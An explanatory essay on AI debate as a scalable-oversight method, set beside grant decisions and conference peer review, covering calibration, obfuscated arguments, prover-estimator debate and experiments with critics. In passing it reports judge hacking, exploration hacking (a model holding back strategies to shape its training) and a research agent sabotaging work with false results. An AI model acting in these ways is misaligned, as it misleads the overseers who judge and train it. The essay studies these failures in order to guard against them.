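# Using arguments for and against a proposal to calibrate a judgement: AI debate, peer review and the limits of the comparison

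## Two advocates, a judge and the meaning of calibration

A foundation is deciding whether to fund a two-year project to test a method for detecting when an AI model is concealing something. Nobody on its staff knows enough to check whether the method could work, so the grant officer asks one specialist to write the best case for funding the project and another to write the best case against it. She reads both, puts the chance of success at 80%, and approves the grant.

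AI developers face a version of the same problem, except that the proposal may come from the AI itself. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) gives the example of asking a model for a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A reader who does not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is right, so they cannot give the model useful feedback. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot check unaided. One proposed answer, from Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei in 2018, is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

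### Advocates and judges

An advocate is a person or model whose task is to argue one side of a question to a judge. The judge, also a person or model, reads the arguments and gives the verdict. In a debate, two advocates argue opposing sides before a judge who is usually less able or less informed than they are, since a judge who could check the answer alone would have little need of them.

A judge can be less informed than the advocates, less able, or both. In some experiments the advocates have read a long story and the judge has not, so the judge sees only the passages they choose to quote. In others the judge has all the same material but is worse at the mathematics or the logic. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of gap, using large language models (LLMs) as advocates and judges. The grant officer probably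 has both handicaps, since she has not read the literature and could not follow all of it if she had.

The debate format varies between studies. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave two copies of one model opposite statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, and the two wrote simultaneously because earlier work had found that judges can lean towards whoever speaks second. The judge picked a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards, giving a confidence from 0 to 100 each time. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used detective stories. Their debaters took turns laying out the facts, then accusing a suspect, then rebutting the other side, and the judge had to name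 the culprit. Unlike a foundation assessing a proposal, both teams knew the right answers in advance and could count how often their judges found them.

Researchers usually test whether opposition adds anything by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues unopposed for one answer, though the judge can often ask questions. In the standard version, the experimenters give the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right half the time. Kenton and colleagues intend this as a worst-case imitation of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more frequent. They concede that this makes consultancy a weak baseline. A judge who answers the question without help is a harder baseline to beat.

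The foundation's two specialists wrote without seeing each other's pages, so neither could answer the other and, strictly speaking, they did not hold a debate. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, call this arrangement double consultancy, and they compare its results with those of debate to measure how much refutation contributes. If the grant officer sent each specialist the other's page and asked for a reply, she would have a debate.

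Both specialists also have an assigned side, a position an advocate must defend whether or not it believes it. A chosen side is one the advocate picks. In "open" versions of their experiments, Kenton and colleagues let the consultant, or one of the two debaters, argue for the answer it preferred, and the other debater took the remaining answer. Choosing a side may affect the quality of the advocacy as well as its honesty. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) states its main finding in its title.

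When Samuel Bowman presented debate research from New York University and the AI developer Anthropic, an audience member asked him, in effect, why debaters should be assigned sides. People looking for the truth, the questioner said, do not normally ask someone to defend a view they reject; they use something more like peer review. According to the transcript of *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023), Bowman replied that we can usually assume a person who wants to argue for a claim believes it, but he did not want to assume this of a language model. He thought a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect, was a closer comparison.

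In a looser arrangement, a proposer offers a solution and defends it, and a critic examines it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a version in which the critic may agree with the proposer, both can win or lose, and the judge rules only on whether the solution is correct. The foundation would then ask the second specialist to assess the project rather than argue against it. If that specialist thinks the project is sound, the grant officer hears both specialists support it, which an ordinary debate never allows.

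### Who does what at a machine learning conference

Academic conferences already make decisions from other people's assessments on a large scale, and their reviewing can be compared with debate, with the reviewers as advocates and the area chair as judge. Authors submit a paper anonymously, and three or more reviewers each assess and score it. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, the overall score runs from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), according to its 2026 handbook. After the authors reply, the area chair reads the reviews, leads a discussion and writes a "meta-review" recommending acceptance or rejection. ICML (2026), another large conference, tells its area chairs to rely on what the reviews contain and not just on average scores. In *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the NeurIPS organisers told area chairs that their judgement "largely determines our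 program". Senior area chairs, who each oversee about ten area chairs at NeurIPS, compare recommendations across them, and the program chairs, who run the whole process, settle the decisions. At ICLR, a third such conference, the 2021 cycle took ten weeks from assigning papers to deciding on them, according to a table in *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (Arous, Kennard and colleagues, 2026). NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track that year had 21,575 submissions, 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs, or about 13 papers for every area chair, and accepted roughly one paper in four.

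### What calibration means

The grant officer's 80% can be tested, but not on one proposal. Calibration is the match between a judge's stated confidence and how often the judge is right, so about 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated judge holds at 80% prove true. If the officer says 80% about ten proposals and six succeed, she looks overconfident, because about eight should have succeeded. But with only ten proposals, a perfectly calibrated judge would still see six or fewer successes about one time in eight. If she had said 80% about a hundred proposals and sixty had succeeded, bad luck would no longer be a plausible explanation.

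The Brier score puts a number on this. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. On each of the six successes her gap is 0.2, and on each of the four failures it is 0.8:

(6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8²) / 10 = (0.24 + 2.56) / 10 = 0.28

If she had said 60% every time, she would have scored 0.24. The difference of 0.04 is due to her overconfidence and equals the square of the gap between 80% and 60%. Someone who said 50% for every proposal would have scored 0.25, which is also better than her score.

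Saying 60% every time, though, doesn't help anyone choose between proposals. That requires discrimination, the ability to give good proposals higher scores than bad ones, whatever the scale. Discrimination is a separate skill from calibration. A judge who gave 95% to each of the six proposals that went on to succeed and 85% to each of the four that failed would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated.

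| What the judge says about the ten proposals | Average stated chance | Brier score | Every success ranked above every failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all ten | 80% | 0.28 | No |
| 60% for all ten | 60% | 0.24 | No |
| 95% for the six successes, 85% for the four failures | 91% | 0.29 | Yes |

The judge with the flawless ranking has the worst Brier score of the three. Whether this matters depends on the decision. A foundation with money for exactly six projects could fund this judge's top six without a mistake. A foundation that funds anything above 80% would fund all ten, including the four that fail. This judge's fault is also easier to repair than that of the judge who says 60% about everything. Someone who learned from past outcomes that this judge's "85%" means failure could relabel the numbers, but relabelling can't produce a ranking from identical scores.

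Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is the same for all three judges. Each thinks every proposal more likely than not to succeed, so each gets six out of ten right. Kenton and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both use accuracy as their main measure, but a gain in accuracy does not by itself show that the judge's stated confidence deserves more trust. People working on debate want both accuracy and calibration. Michael describes the goal as a judge calibrated well enough to avoid serious mistakes, and Bowman would rather have a judge stay at 50-50 than back the more impressive debater without a fully satisfactory reason.

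People who organise peer review use the word "calibration" for something else. Some reviewers are harsh and some are lenient, and calibrating them means putting their scores on one scale. Ding, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review*, write a reviewer's score as

score = β(true quality) + noise

where β is a function peculiar to that reviewer. A harsh reviewer's β might turn a decent paper into a 3 and a lenient reviewer's might turn the same paper into a 5, so the paper's fate depends partly on who happens to read it. Conferences do try to correct for this: *The IJCNN 2025 Review Process* (2026) describes an experimental adjustment for reviewer-specific bias at a neural networks conference with 18,996 reviews. The word also covers consistency further up the hierarchy. NeurIPS's *2025 Senior Area Chair (SAC) Guidelines* (2025) list "calibrating decisions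 across ACs" among a senior area chair's duties, which in practice means meetings about borderline papers and about recommendations that go against the reviewers.

Calibration in this sense means agreement between assessors, who can all agree and still be wrong. A conference could put every reviewer on a single scale and still accept many papers whose results nobody can reproduce. Reviewers also do not normally state the probabilities that a Brier score requires. The NeurIPS form asks them to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, but a 4 means "confident in your assessment, but not absolutely certain", which is not a probability of any particular event. The NeurIPS handbook warns area chairs that the confidence score "may be more a measure of personality".

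### Deciding now and training a model

The arguments are useful to the grant officer only if they help her make a better decision. Most research on AI debate also aims to produce a reward for training a model. In the set-up Bowman describes, a judge who ends up 75% confident in answer A gives the debater for A a small positive reward and the debater for B a small negative one. Over many debates, reinforcement learning adjusts the debaters to earn more reward.

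If the grant officer has a weakness for technical vocabulary, she will sometimes fund the wrong project. If a judge with the same weakness hands out rewards in training, the debaters will tend to use more technical vocabulary, and the weakness will affect far more verdicts than it did at the start. Researchers call this judge hacking, which means winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Elasky and colleagues point out that the direction of the error also matters, because approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward the model had earned.

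Evidence about one use therefore applies only partly to the other. Kenton and colleagues did no training. They measured how well judges did with existing models as debaters and treated this as a proxy for the value of debate in training, while noting that the theoretical guarantees apply only once training has converged. Michael said in 2024 that researchers had shown supervisors becoming more accurate, but wanted the models to become more accurate. Training studies have appeared since. Carro and colleagues cite one from 2026 in which training against a weaker judge improved a model's mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge.

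Researchers disagree about what opposed advocates contribute to either use. Supporters of debate hold that two advocates with opposite interests help the judge, because each gains by exposing the other's mistakes and a false claim is harder to defend under attack than a true one. Elasky and colleagues conclude from their experiments that one critique from an independent critic who is free to agree provides most of the benefit. Critics of debate, who can point to the results of Liu and colleagues, argue that advocacy rewards whatever persuades the judge, true or not.

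## The case for opposed advocates

Economists studied the grant officer's problem decades before anyone proposed AI debate. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that all the relevant information comes out when rival parties compete to influence a decision. In their model, the parties can withhold information but cannot falsify it. They found that a shrewd and well-informed decision maker may not need competition under these conditions, because such a person can infer a lot from a party's silence.

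### What a judge can learn from silence

Suppose an applicant has run a pilot study that puts the project's chance of success at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The grant officer knows that the pilot took place and thinks the five results are equally likely. The applicant wants the money and can either show the officer the result or withhold it.

If the officer took silence to mean an average pilot, she would assume 50%. An applicant with 75% or 100% would then do better by showing the result. Silence must therefore come from someone with 0%, 25% or 50%, which average 25%, so the applicant with 50% now has a reason to show the result too. That leaves 0% and 25%, which average 12.5%, so the applicant with 25% also shows it. Only an applicant with 0% has nothing to gain by doing so, and the officer can safely read silence as 0%.

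She needs no opponent for this, but she does need to know whether there was a pilot, because otherwise the applicant's silence may only mean that there wasn't one. She also has to know what the applicant wants and follow the reasoning to its end. Milgrom and Roberts therefore require a decision maker who is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and the parties' preferences.

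Now suppose an officer infers nothing from silence and assumes a 50% chance of success until somebody shows her otherwise. The applicant shows her the good results and hides the bad ones. She therefore says 50% for projects whose true chances are 0%, 25% and 50%, and only a quarter of them succeed. This error disappears if she also hears from an opponent who has seen the same pilot and wants the project rejected. The applicant shows her any result above 50%, the opponent shows her any result below it, and when neither shows her anything, 50% is correct.

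The best economic argument for opposed advocates is that they can make up for a judge's lack of sophistication, but this depends on the advocates really being opposed. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision maker unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or the decision maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for full disclosure is that, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. Two specialists who both want more money for their field don't meet that condition, however much they write.

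### Why two partisans may search harder than one neutral investigator

In that example, somebody had already run the pilot. Usually somebody has to look for the evidence, and Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that partisans have the advantage in this search. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate the model. A decision maker chooses between two opposite options and the status quo. Evidence for only one option moves the decision towards that option. If evidence turns up for both options or for neither, the status quo stands.

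The grant officer's options might be to fund the project, reject it or, by default, pay for a small trial. Suppose a search for evidence on either side costs the searcher $1,200 in effort and succeeds 60% of the time. The officer can't observe the effort, and she can't write a contract that pays for good evidence, because neither party could say in advance what would count. She can only tie the fee to the decision she makes.

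Suppose she hires one neutral investigator and pays a fee whenever the decision moves away from the small trial. An investigator who searches on one side earns the fee 60% of the time. One who searches on both sides earns it only when exactly one search succeeds:

2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%

The second search costs another $1,200 and lowers the investigator's chance of being paid, because it mainly cancels out what the first search found. A bigger fee makes this worse. Paying for the small trial as well doesn't help, since any payment large enough to remove the problem also rewards the investigator for doing nothing. When searches succeed more than half the time, no set of fees will get one person to search on both sides.

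With two advocates, the officer pays each one only if the decision goes that advocate's way. For each advocate, this happens 24% of the time, when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, so a $5,000 fee just covers the $1,200 of effort on average. Both searches take place, and the officer expects to pay $2,400, the same as the searches cost. If the success rate were 40%, she could get a single investigator to do both searches, but she would have to offer $15,000 and would expect to pay $7,200.

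The result depends on the advocates being paid according to the officer's decision. If she could pay for the evidence itself, $2,000 for each piece found would motivate one neutral investigator to look on both sides, and the officer would not need opposed advocates. In Beniers and colleagues' version, the advocates also cannot forge or conceal evidence. If they could conceal it, an advocate looking for a project's strengths might find a fatal weakness and keep quiet. If the opponent then found nothing, the officer would settle for a small trial of a project she should have rejected.

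The assumption that advocates are paid according to the decision fits the training of AI debaters fairly well. The developer has no direct measure of how informative an argument was and rewards the debaters according to the verdict.

Beniers and colleagues add a reason for having the advocates work in turn. If both search at once and the supporter finds something early, the opponent can no longer get the project rejected and can only pull the decision back to the small trial. The officer must therefore pay the opponent something for that outcome too, and some of this money goes to people who did nothing to earn it. If the supporter reports first, the officer can set the opponent's fee based on what the supporter found. But taking turns means a slower decision or less searching. A proposer and a critic also work in this order, with one building a case and the other then attacking it.

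In both models, the judge correctly weighs whatever evidence arrives. John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind studied the effect of a judge's prior bias in a 1972 laboratory experiment. Participants decided a legal case after hearing the evidence from either two opposed advocates or a single presenter. The experimenters had led some participants beforehand to expect guilt, and this expectation influenced their judgements less when opposed advocates presented the evidence. The result supports using opposed advocates to reduce bias, but it doesn't test Dewatripont and Tirole's claim about searching for evidence, because the experimenters supplied the facts.

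### A critic who always finds a flaw

Calibrating a judgement from opposed arguments is harder if advocates can make things up. A critic who instead reports every real flaw and nothing else is very useful. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and that 20% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones contain a real flaw. Of 100 proposals, the critic will report flaws in 50, of which 10 are good, and find none in the other 50, of which 40 are good. The judge should therefore lower the probability that a proposal is good from 50% to 20% if the critic reports a flaw, and raise it to 80% otherwise.

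A critic assigned to argue against a proposal will always allege a flaw. If the judge can't tell true allegations from false ones, it learns nothing from them and should stay at 50%. But the judge may not know which kind of critic it has. If it mistakes this critic for the honest one, it will give every proposal a 20% chance of being good, although half of them are. Its Brier score will be 0.34, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by staying at 50%.

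Now suppose the judge catches half of the false allegations and never strikes down a true one. Fifty of the 100 proposals have no real flaw, and 40 of those are good. The judge strikes down 25 allegations, 20 of them against good proposals, so a proposal is 80% likely to be good if the judge strikes down the allegation against it. Of the 75 allegations that stand, 30 are against good proposals, so the judge should put the chance that a proposal is good at 40% if the allegation against it stands.

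| False allegations the judge catches | Chance the proposal is good if the allegation stands | Chance it is good if the judge strikes the allegation down | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | – | 0.25 |
| Half | 40% | 80% | 0.22 |
| 90% | 25% | 80% | 0.18 |
| All | 20% | 80% | 0.16 |

A judge who catches every false allegation does as well with the relentless critic as with the honest one. So the usefulness of an advocate with an assigned side depends on how often the judge catches its false allegations. A second advocate, who defends the proposal, can help the judge catch them because it has the motive and, usually, the knowledge to show that an allegation is false.

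The defender will also attack true allegations. If the judge rejects half the false ones but the defender persuades it to reject a quarter of the true ones as well, a proposal is 44% likely to be good when the judge accepts the allegation and 60% likely when it rejects it. The judge has then lost most of what it had gained. A case for debate therefore needs some reason to think that true allegations survive the exchange better than false ones.

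### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) offer such a reason in *AI safety via debate*. In their game, two AI agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum: one agent's gain is the other's loss, so neither can gain by letting the other's mistake pass.

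The judge can be far weaker than the agents because the agents narrow their disagreement to something the judge can check. One of the paper's examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. There are 97 up to 512 and 75 above it, so if her counts add up to 173, at least one is wrong. Bob points to a half she got wrong, she splits it in two and gives a count for each part, and he points again. After ten rounds they are arguing about one number, which Alice calls prime and Bob does not. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and whether that number is prime. Doubling the range adds one more round.

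The same method suits ordinary arguments. Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob answers that Bali is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of argument, not a full list of each place's merits. But if both agents are arguing as well as they can, the fact that neither found a better line is evidence about the arguments they didn't make. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur who couldn't assess a single professional move can still watch two professionals finish a game and see who has more points.

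They make the idea precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be a judge who can check only simple things, q the question, x Alice's argument and y Bob's reply. After one exchange Alice can win if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes

More rounds add more alternations of "there is" and "for every". A judge working alone can settle problems in the class P, which a computer can solve in a reasonable time. With one advocate who supplies a proof to check, the judge can settle problems in NP. With two opposed advocates and a reasonable number of rounds, the judge can settle problems in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in many board games and which most computer scientists believe is far larger than NP. The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call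 it an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach PSPACE.

For people and real models, *AI safety via debate* (2018) relies on its central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In the earlier example, this means that judges catch false allegations much more often than they strike down true ones. If the claim holds, the hope is that the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. The paper acknowledges that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical matter. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) adds that the 2018 paper mentions the zero-sum rule without formalising or analysing the resulting game.

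The original proposal also differs from most later experiments in letting the agents choose their sides, and they may even give the same answer. Irving and colleagues didn't want to reward an agent for fooling the judge, and they assigned one to lie only for testing.

The experimenters trained a judge to recognise a handwritten digit from six randomly chosen pixels, which it did 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. With four, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. The liar had to name its false digit at the start. When it could adapt its claim during the game, accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, so a good part of the benefit came from making the liar commit to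 one claim. As in Milgrom and Roberts's model, the debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them. An advocate writing about a research proposal has much more freedom.

In the basic game, a debater wins by exposing a single flaw, which suits a proof but not a case built from many weak pieces of evidence. A supporter of the grant might cite five small studies, each of which could easily be wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters in such cases state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. They thought this would need experiments, because people find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

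### Obfuscated arguments

Bob wins the prime-counting game because he can always tell which half of the range contains the mistake. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020 that debaters can't always do this. They described an "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many parts, one of which must be wrong, but neither debater can work out which.

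In the standard example, which again uses primes, two debaters are given the product of two very large primes and asked whether it is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, so both know the answer, but Alice says that it is. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he would have to find a factor to say which, and some widely used encryption depends on nobody being able to do that for numbers this large. He has to guess a range, so he will probably pick the wrong one and lose.

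This objection is serious because the lie here is easy to tell and practically impossible to refute in the way the rules of the debate require. The problem came up in experiments with human debaters, and it could also arise with a research proposal. A specialist may be sure that a 40-step argument for a new detection method is wrong, because its conclusion contradicts well-established results, but still be unable to name the faulty step. A judge who requires the critic to name that step will side with the proposal.

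One remedy is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in enough detail for a human to check any part of it. This makes it harder to hide a flaw, but it gives up the main attraction of debate, which was that nobody had to write or read the whole argument.

### An opponent who gives probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, answer the objection by changing the opponent's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks the problem into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. He says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. The protocol works as follows:

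1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the question into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they hang together. He can say, for example, that exactly one of them is false without saying which.
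4. The protocol draws a set of answers at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what they would imply for the question. If the result differs from his earlier probability in the direction Alice named, he pays her the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she pays him.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, presumably one she thinks Bob has misjudged. It becomes the question for the next round, and Bob's probability for it carries over.
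6. In the last round a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

Leaving aside a multiplier that makes later rounds worth more, Alice's payment in each round is

direction × (outcome − Bob's probability)

where the direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right", and the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. This makes calibration part of the game. The grant officer of the first section said 80% about ten proposals, of which six succeeded. Had she been Bob, an Alice who called "too high" every time would have lost 0.2 on each of the six and won 0.8 on each of the four, a profit of 0.2 per proposal. If eight had succeeded, Alice would have made nothing.

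Being right on average doesn't fully protect Bob. Suppose he gives all ten proposals a 60% chance of success, and Alice knows which four will fail. She calls "too high" on those four and "too low" on the other six, and makes an average of 0.48 per proposal. To be safe, Bob must be calibrated on every group of claims that Alice can tell apart, so he needs discrimination at least as good as hers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalise this as indistinguishability: any test Alice applies must give nearly the same average result on the true answers as on answers drawn from Bob's probabilities.

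In the obfuscated case, Bob can meet that standard without finding the flaw. Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true, which fits his opening view that the whole claim is false. If Alice picks a subclaim and calls "too low", she wins 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. The specialist facing the 40-step argument could also meet the standard by saying that one step is wrong but they can't tell which, although that answer would have lost the original game.

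Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator in the protocol can match a dishonest prover on average while using a comparable amount of computation. They also prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win against any estimator.

An argument is stable if small chances of error in its subclaims can't add up to a large chance of error in its conclusion. It has stability ρ if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose that 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Someone would have to overturn ten of the 40, or a quarter, to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100, so a 1% doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. A low ρ also reduces the number of debates needed for training. If every claim has ten subclaims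 and the debate goes four rounds deep, an opponent who challenges subclaims at random might need about 10,000 debates to catch one lie. With a ρ of 4, the new protocol gives a useful signal after on the order of 256 debates.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and they suggest that debaters could use proof-checking software for mathematical subclaims and probabilities only for messier evidence. The rejections are a drawback when judging research proposals. Many good projects depend on one delicate step, and a foundation that wants to fund some of them would have little use for a method that reliably rejects them all.

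The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The procedure that constructs one requires access to the true answers, so nobody could run it, and it is not known whether ordinary training would find such an estimator. The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so they don't ensure the right verdict on any one question. The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error that arose from the definition of stability. Three of the co-authors found and corrected it.

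The estimator is hardly an advocate compared with the debaters in the 2018 game. It presents no arguments and can win only by being well calibrated. The protocol is still adversarial, since Alice gains from any mistake in Bob's probabilities, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks the original's exchange of argument and counterargument. It therefore gives a judge less opportunity to learn from hearing two sides argue.

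### What has to be true for debate to make a system safe

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, ask what a developer would have to show before relying on all this. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate, with the prover-estimator protocol in mind, and keeps training it while it is in use. The argument then needs several assumptions:

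- The models try every strategy that would earn a high reward. A model could avoid using a good counterargument so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues say that they don't yet know how to rule this out.
- No debater can win with an obfuscated argument.
- The human judgements at the end of the debates are mostly right, and so are the models that imitate those judgements to save human time. Random errors should wash out in training, but errors that many people share will not.
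- The arguments are stable. If they aren't, the system should return no answer, so this affects its usefulness more than its safety.
- The stakes are low, in the sense that a few wrong actions can't cause a disaster before further training corrects the model.

Buhl and colleagues expect the assumption about human judgement to be among the hardest to defend. It also matters for calibration, because the protocol's last round checks the estimator against a human verdict. If people consistently overrate a certain kind of evidence, an estimator that overrates it to the same degree will look well calibrated.

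Buhl and colleagues also point out a gap in the protocol. A prover could change the meaning of a word from one subclaim to the next, so that each subclaim is true but the conclusion is false. A judge who sees only the last subclaim would never notice. Some other forms of debate let a debater cross-examine the opponent about such inconsistencies, and Buhl and colleagues hope that someone will combine cross-examination with this protocol. They conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

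### Splitting the judge into four

A more practical proposal puts the opposed advocates inside an AI judge. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of running systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrites instructions and another scores the results. The scoring model was too lenient on code quality, giving too much credit for tidy names and helpful comments and too little weight to faults that would appear only when the code ran. Six rounds of rewriting its scoring guide brought its scores closer to the reference scores, but only up to a point. The one reliable improvement came from making it write out its reasoning before its scores.

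Wahi argues that when a single judge gathers the facts, makes the favourable and critical cases and gives the verdict in one pass, the two cases are never really tested against each other. The proposed design gives these jobs to four roles with separate instructions. An examiner lists what is in the code, such as which errors it handles and what the tests cover, but is not allowed to comment on quality. An advocate argues for the highest score that this record supports. A challenger argues the opposite case from the same record. An adjudicator checks the challenger's findings against the record, discards the speculative ones and gives the verdict.

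The separate examiner gives the judge an agreed list of facts to check allegations against, which should help the judge catch more of the false ones. This addresses a difficulty that recurred throughout the worked example. It also brings the process somewhat closer to Milgrom and Roberts's assumption that advocates can't falsify evidence, though advocates can still exaggerate what a fact implies.

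The challenger's findings carry fixed penalties. If the adjudicator confirms a serious unhandled failure, for example, the code can score no more than 2 out of 5 for robustness, whatever the advocate argues. Wahi wants to stop judges deciding how much a confirmed fault matters, on the grounds that this discretion lets them be lenient. The rule would work badly for the proposals in the earlier example, because a fifth of the good ones had a real flaw and would be lost if the judge automatically marked them down. Fixed penalties make sense only for faults that good work almost never has.

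Nobody has tested the design, which Wahi presents as a hypothesis. Wahi warns that the two advocates may fail to address each other's arguments, leaving the judge as lenient as before but more confident. The obvious test would be to run the design on the 54 code directories on which the single judge fell short. That test would be imperfect, because senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories and a model tuned to match the engineers scored the other 39.

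## The case that one independent critic is enough

The grant officer could show the application to a second specialist who has no stake in it and ask whether the project would work. This is simpler than hiring opposed advocates, and if debate helps mainly because another capable person reads the proposal, it should give her most of the benefit. She also wouldn't have to sort through objections from an advocate who would object to any proposal.

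### A critic who may agree

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested this idea on AI models, using copies of the same model as proposer and critic. The critic first agreed or disagreed with the proposer's solution. The two then argued for two rounds without changing sides, and a weaker model gave the verdict. For comparison, the researchers ran a consultancy in which the proposer defended its own solution. This was a fairer baseline than a consultant defending an assigned answer.

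The problems were 976 programming tasks, graded by hidden tests, and the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where a solution counts only if every cell is right. The judge saw each problem and solution in full, so the critic could only help the judge check the solution, whereas the debaters in the 2018 digit experiment helped by revealing evidence.

The judges' scores were macro-F1 scores, which penalise a judge for accepting nearly everything. The F1 score for "correct" verdicts combines the share of those verdicts that are right with the share of correct solutions the judge accepts. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for "incorrect" verdicts. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts them all is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 37.5 out of 100.

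| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Verdicts that accepted a wrong solution, consultancy → debate | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
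| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

Three of the five pairs improved a lot and two showed no detectable gain, although the experiment could have missed an improvement of 3 to 5 points. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong, and its judge accepted roughly six in ten of those under consultancy and one in three when there was a critic. In the three pairs that improved, judges rejected correct solutions no more often with a critic than without one.

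Elasky and colleagues then removed the rebuttals, so the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening. In the pairs that had gained from debate, the judge's verdict matched its verdict after a full debate 94–99% of the time. With the Gemini models, this cut the cost of each puzzle from about 49 cents to 13.

Adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't help the judge. On the programming tasks, with two consultants each defending their own solution, the larger Qwen pair's judge did not do significantly better than with one consultant, and the smaller pair's judge did 5.6 points worse. The judge seems to have needed someone to assess the solution rather than a second advocate.

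### When a critique helps

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critic to be useful. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than summarise them as testimony.

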